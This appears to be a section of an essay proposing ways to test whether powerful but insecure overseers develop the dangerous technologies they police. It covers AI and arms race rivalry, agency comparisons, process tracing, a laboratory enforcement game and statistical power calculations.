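Rivalry with existing powers can explain most of what these governments have done to get ahead in AI. In its strategy, the Pentagon calls the change "a race" and urges the armed forces to build on their lead over adversaries, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Government Executive (2026) traces the June memorandum to a White House view that security agencies were adopting AI too slowly while rivals such as China improved. China is close enough behind for this worry to be reasonable, and its own military programme responds to a much stronger American one.

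The American government has also passed up steps it would have reason to take if it feared domestic challengers. It has not taken over the leading companies or banned open-weight models, and the June memorandum encourages agencies to buy from several suppliers so that they don't depend on one.

Officials would probably cite a foreign rival whatever their motives, since that reason is the most likely to win them funding. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* also looks beyond China. It promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", which would include future ones. Rivalry explains China's domestic controls least well, because competing with another country gives the government no reason to stop chatbots from criticising socialism.

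If rivalry is the main cause of the American effort, an agreement that reliably restrained China should reduce American demand for a lead. International oversight would then make a race less likely. Tabarrok's fear would still apply to a regime that used AI against its own people, because an agreement between governments would not reassure rulers who fear their citizens.

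## How the claim could be tested

Nobody appears to have run a study designed to test Tabarrok's claim. A researcher would first have to settle what the claim rules out, because *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* predicts both enforced stagnation and a search for dangerous technologies. A regime that closed its own laboratories would fit the first prediction and one that expanded them would fit the second, so almost any record could pass as support.

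A testable version of the claim might be that powerful overseers who could lose their position develop the technology they police more than other overseers do, even after allowing for their mandates, rivals and detection work. This version is wrong if they develop it no more than weak or secure overseers do. It doesn't cover stagnation, which would need a separate test.

### What each motive predicts

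The displacement, rivalry, knowledge and bureaucratic motives should lead an overseer to respond differently when its circumstances change. The table shows the expected effect on its development work if each motive were the only one present.

| Motive | A rival disappears | The overseer's own position weakens | Inspectors can reliably detect cheating | The budget shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Work continues, aimed at possible future challengers | Work grows | Work continues | Officials protect whatever would best defeat a challenger |
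| Rivalry | Work shrinks | Little change | Work continues while the rival has the weapon | Officials protect whatever matches the rival |
| Knowledge | Work continues at laboratory scale | Little change | Work stops or moves to a new unknown | Officials protect small studies and drop production |
| Bureaucratic | Work continues with a new justification | Little change | Work continues with a new justification | Officials protect the largest employers and contracts |

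Most overseers probably have several motives at once, so changes in their work are better evidence than the amount of work they do. When a rival disappears, the change that follows is fairly good evidence of whether rivalry was a motive, but it doesn't separate the other motives from each other. American research budgets after the Soviet collapse in 1991 are an example.

The best time to test this claim is when an overseer's own position weakens, because only fear of displacement gives officials a direct reason to respond to that with weapons. The threat has to be one that the weapon could defeat, unlike the vote that removed José Bustani from the OPCW. It also should not come from a known foreign rival, because rivalry would then lead to the same response.

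Budget cuts help to distinguish fear of displacement from bureaucratic momentum as motives. Suppose an agency that must cut spending runs an old missile plant with 5,000 workers and a laboratory where 50 people study a weapon that a future challenger might choose. Officials who feared displacement would shrink the plant to save the laboratory, while officials who wanted to protect jobs and contracts would do the opposite.

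### Comparing oversight bodies

Researchers could test the claim by comparing many overseers at once. They would use statutes and treaties to list every body that had legal authority to inspect and restrict certain technologies in a given period. If they worked from histories of weapons programmes instead, they would mostly find overseers that had built something. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes re-examined three well-known studies that had chosen cases by their outcome. She reached different conclusions when she used cases chosen without regard to outcome.

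For each body, coders would score three things:

- Enforcement power: whether it can enter sites without consent, impose penalties or use force.
- Exposure to displacement: whether somebody could take over its functions or remove its leaders, and whether anyone has recently tried.
- Dangerous research: whether it develops the policed technology beyond what its mandate and its detection work require.

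Oppenheimer's distinction between finding out what could explode and perfecting a weapon would help draw the line for research. For exposure, coders could start from *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), which classifies regulators partly by how independent they are of elected officials. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) is a good model for publishing such judgements, because it gives general rules and then briefly summarises the evidence for each case.

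Suppose the researchers compare ten bodies that are both powerful and exposed with ten that are weak or secure, and find that eight of the first group and two of the second do dangerous research. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that a split at least this uneven would arise by chance. There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten of the twenty bodies do the research, and 2,126 of them put at least eight in the first group. Doubling that share, to include equally uneven splits in the other direction, gives a probability of about 0.02, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

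With seven against two, the probability rises to about 0.07, so changing the judgement about one agency would make a significant result insignificant. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) found this problem in similar data. In *Survivability not Superiority*, they re-examined a finding that states with larger nuclear arsenals than their opponents tend to win crises, and showed that it was extremely sensitive to how the original author had coded the variables. Researchers comparing overseers should publish the result under every reasonable coding.

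A sample of twenty could also easily miss a real effect. If 80 per cent of powerful and exposed overseers did dangerous research and 20 per cent of the others did, the study would reach significance only about 64 per cent of the time. With true rates of 60 and 30 per cent, that would fall to about 12 per cent. Agencies of the same government share rivals and budgets, so twenty bodies may provide much less information than twenty independent cases.

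A failure to find a difference would therefore be weak evidence against the claim. If four bodies in each group did such research, the true difference could still be as large as about 43 percentage points in either direction. With 40 bodies in each group and the same rates, the margin would shrink to about 21 points. Supporters could say beforehand how large a difference they expect. If they expected 30 points, equal rates in the larger sample would be evidence against them. Researchers probably could not find 80 suitable bodies, though, because most overseers have little enforcement power.

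Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, made a larger comparison, using scores that the White House budget office had given to programmes in 144 US agencies between 2002 and 2008. Agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 47.9 out of 100 for meeting their goals, against 56.9 for the rest. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2 per cent of the time. Only 11 of the 144 agencies did nothing but regulate, so pure overseers are hard to find for comparison.

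The scores, which came from a Republican administration, also tended to be higher for agencies with more conservative reputations. A difference in reputation as large as that between the Departments of Labor and the Interior was associated with a difference of about 11 points, more than the gap Carrigan was studying. He could adjust for this because somebody else had already rated the agencies' politics. People coding overseers for weapons research will also have opinions about them, so those who score the research should not know how their colleagues have scored power and exposure.

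### Following overseers through a change

Comparing an agency with its own past controls for many of the lasting differences between agencies. Researchers could record the agency's spending on dangerous research, the number of staff assigned to it, and the number of new projects approved, for five years before and after a change. They would then compare the trends with those at similar agencies that had no such change.

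If the claim is right, the body that keeps the laboratories after a split like the Atomic Energy Commission's in 1975 should do less weapons work. If its development budget fell from 100 to 80 after the split, while budgets at similar undivided agencies fell from 100 to 85, the split would explain only about 5 points of the 20-point fall. Finding no extra fall across a number of splits would count against the claim as it applies to agencies. The government above them might still keep funding the laboratories because it fears displacement.

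Governments often split agencies because of a disaster, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the split from the effect of the disaster. In April 2010 an explosion on an oil rig caused a huge spill in the Gulf of Mexico. About a month later, as Carrigan describes, the US government began to break up the Minerals Management Service, which had regulated offshore drilling while also promoting it and collecting its revenue. Any regulator would probably have behaved differently after such a spill, even without a reorganisation. A better comparison group would be agencies that suffered a similar scandal but were not split.

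When an arms control treaty expires, researchers can observe what a state does once it is free to seek a lead. A government driven by rivalry should stop at about its rival's level, while one that wanted superiority would keep building. New START, which expired in February 2026, is a current case. Before it expired, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, the former American negotiator Rose Gottemoeller warned that Russia could quickly pull ahead if the United States began adding warheads to its missiles. American restraint might therefore reflect fear of losing an arms race rather than a lack of interest in superiority.

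The end of a treaty can also remove the means of measuring what follows. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* records that Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. If analysts couldn't be sure whether Russia was above the limit while the treaty was in force, they will struggle to detect a small rise after it ends. New types of missile would be easier to count than warheads added to existing missiles, because new types need test flights.

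Leadership crises offer the closest thing to a direct test of whether fear of displacement drives weapons research. Researchers could count approvals of new weapons research in the three years after failed coups, disputed successions and narrowly survived confidence votes, and compare them with the regime's own earlier record and with similar regimes that had no such crisis. Approvals are a better measure than finished weapons, which may take a decade to appear. A ruler's sudden death from natural causes would be especially useful because its timing would not depend on the weapons programme. The claim would look weaker if crises led to more guards and informers but no additional research on dangerous capabilities.

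### Reading the files written before a decision

Officials' papers may show why they made the decisions that budgets record. An archival study would code the reasons officials gave before individual decisions, such as whether to approve a new warhead, and would include proposals they rejected. Two coders would work independently from documents with the outcome removed. They would treat private notes separately from budget requests, where officials have most reason to cite a foreign rival.

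This method is a form of process tracing, in which researchers test explanations of a case against detailed evidence of how events unfolded. Ricks and Liu (2018) provide a step-by-step checklist for designing such a study. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, describes several kinds of evidence that process tracing can use, including "hoop tests" and "smoking guns". Failing a hoop test rules an explanation out, but passing doesn't prove it. For example, if officials built the weapon to keep out a possible challenger, they must have known of that challenger before they approved it. Finding a smoking gun strongly supports an explanation, but not finding one does little to weaken it. An example would be a private memo calling for a weapon so that nobody could ever remove the leadership.

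Researchers who search enough files may find a smoking gun even for a false explanation. Jacobs (2019) gives the example of a clue that turns up 20 per cent of the time if the hypothesis is true and 5 per cent if it is false. A researcher who looks for five such clues has a 23 per cent chance of finding at least one even if the hypothesis is false.

The number of failed searches therefore affects how strongly a clue supports the claim. Using Jacobs's figures, suppose a researcher starts out thinking the displacement motive is 50 per cent likely to explain a decision. If the researcher looks for one clue and finds it, the probability rises to 80 per cent. If the researcher looks for five clues, finding exactly one raises it to only 67 per cent, and finding none lowers it to about 30 per cent. A reader who knew about the one memo but not the four failed searches would be much too confident.

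Such failures seldom appear in print. Jacobs examined 94 political science articles that used qualitative evidence and found none that undermined its own main argument. His remedy is preregistration, in which researchers deposit a dated plan before seeing the evidence. They can still explore whatever they find, but only the planned analyses count as tests. Haven, Errington and colleagues consulted experts in repeated rounds about such plans in *Preregistering Qualitative Research*. The Center for Open Science offers a template and lets researchers keep a plan private for up to four years.

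A plan for testing the claim is credible only if the researchers could not already have seen the evidence. The hydrogen bomb decision would be a poor test because historians have quoted its papers for decades. Researchers would do better to use that case to write the coding rules, then apply them to files that an archive has yet to open. Even unopened files aren't completely new evidence if the officials' public arguments are known. Jacobs treats private arguments as only moderately independent of public ones, so files that repeat the public arguments should change few minds.

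In this design, fear of losing authority should appear more often before approvals than before rejections if the claim is true. If it appeared before 40 per cent of approvals and 20 per cent of rejections, researchers would need about 80 decisions of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Similar rates in a sample of that size would count against the claim, particularly if the rates were also similar in private papers.

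### A game with a forbidden tool

A laboratory game can randomly vary an enforcer's power and security. It can also let the enforcer develop what it forbids others to develop, which existing experiments don't allow.

Each group could have five players, one of them the enforcer. The other four earn money from projects and can secretly work on a forbidden tool. A strong enforcer can inspect them and stop the work, while a weak one can only report it. In half of the groups, another player has a one-in-five chance of taking over the enforcer's post unless the enforcer has the tool, and in the other half nobody can take the post. Combining these two conditions gives four kinds of group, or "arms". Enforcers in all four arms may develop the tool, at a cost and with some risk of an accident that wipes out everyone's future earnings.

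Suppose each player can still earn 50, but the enforcer must keep the post to receive a share. The tool costs 4 and carries a 10 per cent risk of an accident. A replaceable enforcer can expect 0.8 × 50 = 40 by abstaining and 0.9 × 50 − 4 = 41 by developing the tool. Developing it therefore gains the enforcer 1 on average, while the other four players lose 5 each. An enforcer whose post is safe can expect 50 by abstaining and 41 by developing, so one who still develops the tool must be curious, confused or motivated by something besides money.

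The number of groups needed depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. If p₁ is the share of secure enforcers who develop the tool and p₂ the share of replaceable ones, the number needed in each arm is roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The figure 7.85 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual significance level. For a rise from 20 to 35 per cent, the formula gives about 135 groups per arm, or 540 groups and 2,700 people across all four arms. If replaceable enforcers developed the tool no more often than secure ones, a study of this size could rule out a rise of more than about 10 points. That would be much clearer evidence against the claim than finding no difference among twenty agencies.

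Tabarrok's argument suggests that power and insecurity are most dangerous together. To test this, researchers would need to check whether replaceability has a larger effect on strong enforcers than on weak ones. If replaceability raised the rate by 15 points among strong enforcers and not at all among weak ones, they would need about 247 groups per arm, or nearly 5,000 people. A pilot with weak enforcers would show whether the larger study was worth the money.

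The effect may also occur only in certain people. Maner and Mead (2010), in *The essential tension between leadership and power*, ran five experiments with leaders of small groups. Most leaders acted in the group's interest. But when their position was insecure, leaders with a strong desire for dominance withheld information from their group and excluded a highly skilled member. If only a third of enforcers are like this, a 15-point rise among them would appear as a 5-point rise overall, and detecting it would take about 1,090 groups in each arm. Screening volunteers with a questionnaire and choosing enforcers who score high on dominance would be cheaper, and also more realistic if ambitious people are more likely to seek powerful posts.

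This selfish behaviour disappeared when Maner and Mead's groups competed against a rival group. The enforcement game should therefore include sessions with and without a rival group. If insecure enforcers developed the tool mainly when they had no outside rival, a world government could be more dangerous than the overseers in the historical record, all of which had rivals. If they developed it mainly when a rival group had it, rivalry would better explain why they did so.

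### Secrecy, reverse causation and mandates

Historical studies will miss some secret programmes. Before the 1990s, most coders would have recorded the Soviet biological weapons programme as doubtful or absent. Suppose eight of ten powerful overseers do dangerous research but four of those eight hide it successfully, while two of ten weak overseers do it openly. Researchers would find four programmes among the powerful overseers and two among the weak ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. If researchers coded doubtful programmes as "unknown", they could calculate the result twice, first assuming that all of them existed and then that none did. If the two results disagree, the data can't settle the question.

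Dates are often uncertain even for known programmes. In *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, Montgomery and Sagan (2009) criticise statistical studies for seldom checking whether their findings hold under different start and end dates, and for overlooking bureaucratic power. The second omission would be serious here, because researchers could attribute work to fear of displacement when it was done to keep a laboratory in business. Coders should therefore record jobs and contracts for every overseer they study.

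States may also have had the weapons before they began policing others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised only states that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers, so their arsenals can't be a result of their role under the treaty. Researchers should count only work that began after a body received its powers. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a government that already plans to build a weapon may first seek control over everybody else's work.

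Studies of whether the treaty prevents proliferation face the same difficulty. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that a state with no interest in the bomb loses nothing by joining, so members might have stayed non-nuclear without the treaty. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by comparing members and non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated that members had a 1.14 per cent chance of pursuing the bomb in a given year, against 6.65 per cent for non-members. Researchers could match overseers by how likely each was to receive strong powers. But matching can't account for intentions that a government hides, and a sample of twenty would contain few good matches.

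An overseer's founders may also require the work that the claim attributes to the overseer's own ambitions, as they did in the plan for the Atomic Development Authority. Coders should therefore record what each mandate requires before they see the body's programme, and count only later additions to those requirements as evidence. Broad mandates are harder to code. The Authority's duty to lead the world in atomic knowledge, for example, could cover almost any research. Results for bodies with such mandates should be reported separately.

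### Extrapolating to a world government

No global regime of the kind Tabarrok fears has ever existed. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, prove that the further a prediction is from the available data, the more it depends on the model used to make it.

Suppose a survey found that 60 per cent of overseers with three powerful rivals were doing dangerous research, compared with 50 per cent of those with two and 40 per cent of those with one. A straight line through these figures predicts 30 per cent for overseers with none. But if overseers needed at least one rival to justify any of this work, the true figure would be zero. If leaders turned against their own side once no outsider threatened them, as in Maner and Mead's experiments, it might be 70 per cent. The survey would fit all three predictions equally well because it included no overseers without rivals.

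The laboratory game can include enforcers with no outside rival, but its players risk only small sums for about an hour. Their behaviour could show whether enforcers build weapons more or less often when rivals disappear, but not how often a real government would build one. The best historical substitute would be overseers that lost their only serious rival, but there are very few of these. Researchers who report a probability for a world government should say which model produced it and what other reasonable models predict.

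### Testing safeguards

The same studies could test ways to restrain an overseer, such as separating inspection from development. Researchers comparing agencies could code whether the same officials control both, and those studying agency splits could measure what happens when a government divides them. In the game, one player could inspect while another decided whether to develop the tool. If the separation reduced the rate from 35 to 20 per cent, about 135 groups per arm would again be enough to detect the effect. Detecting a fall to only 30 per cent would take about 1,370 groups per arm, so a laboratory study is likely to miss a small benefit.

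Carrigan's work gives some reason to expect benefits from separating functions, but in his data, agencies that combined research with other programmes performed no worse than the rest. He also argues that separation can do harm when the people doing the work need to coordinate closely. Inspectors may need advice from weapons scientists, as the IAEA's did in Iraq after 1991, so a study should measure missed violations as well as dangerous research.

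*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) finds that agencies with many programmes do worse largely because they have to take conflicting stances towards the same people. An agency that inspects private laboratories while competing with them has this problem. The Atomic Energy Commission had much less of it, because it armed against one party and licensed another. If the same pattern holds for dangerous research, splitting an agency's roles should help more where the agency inspects its own competitors.

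The game could also test a safer substitute for the forbidden tool, a detector that exposes cheating but doesn't protect the enforcer's post. Enforcers who wanted only to do their job should buy the detector and leave the tool alone. If replaceable enforcers bought both, that would suggest something closer to a displacement motive, and the researchers could see whether a public record of every purchase discouraged them.

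The researchers could also reduce what an enforcer loses when it is replaced. In the example above, a replaced enforcer loses all 50 of its remaining earnings. If it received a pension of 25, abstaining would be worth 45, while developing the tool would still be worth 41. An enforcer that cared only about money would no longer want the tool, so any that kept developing it would have to value the position for some other reason. Pensions might also make enforcers careless, which the researchers could check by counting the violations that enforcers missed.
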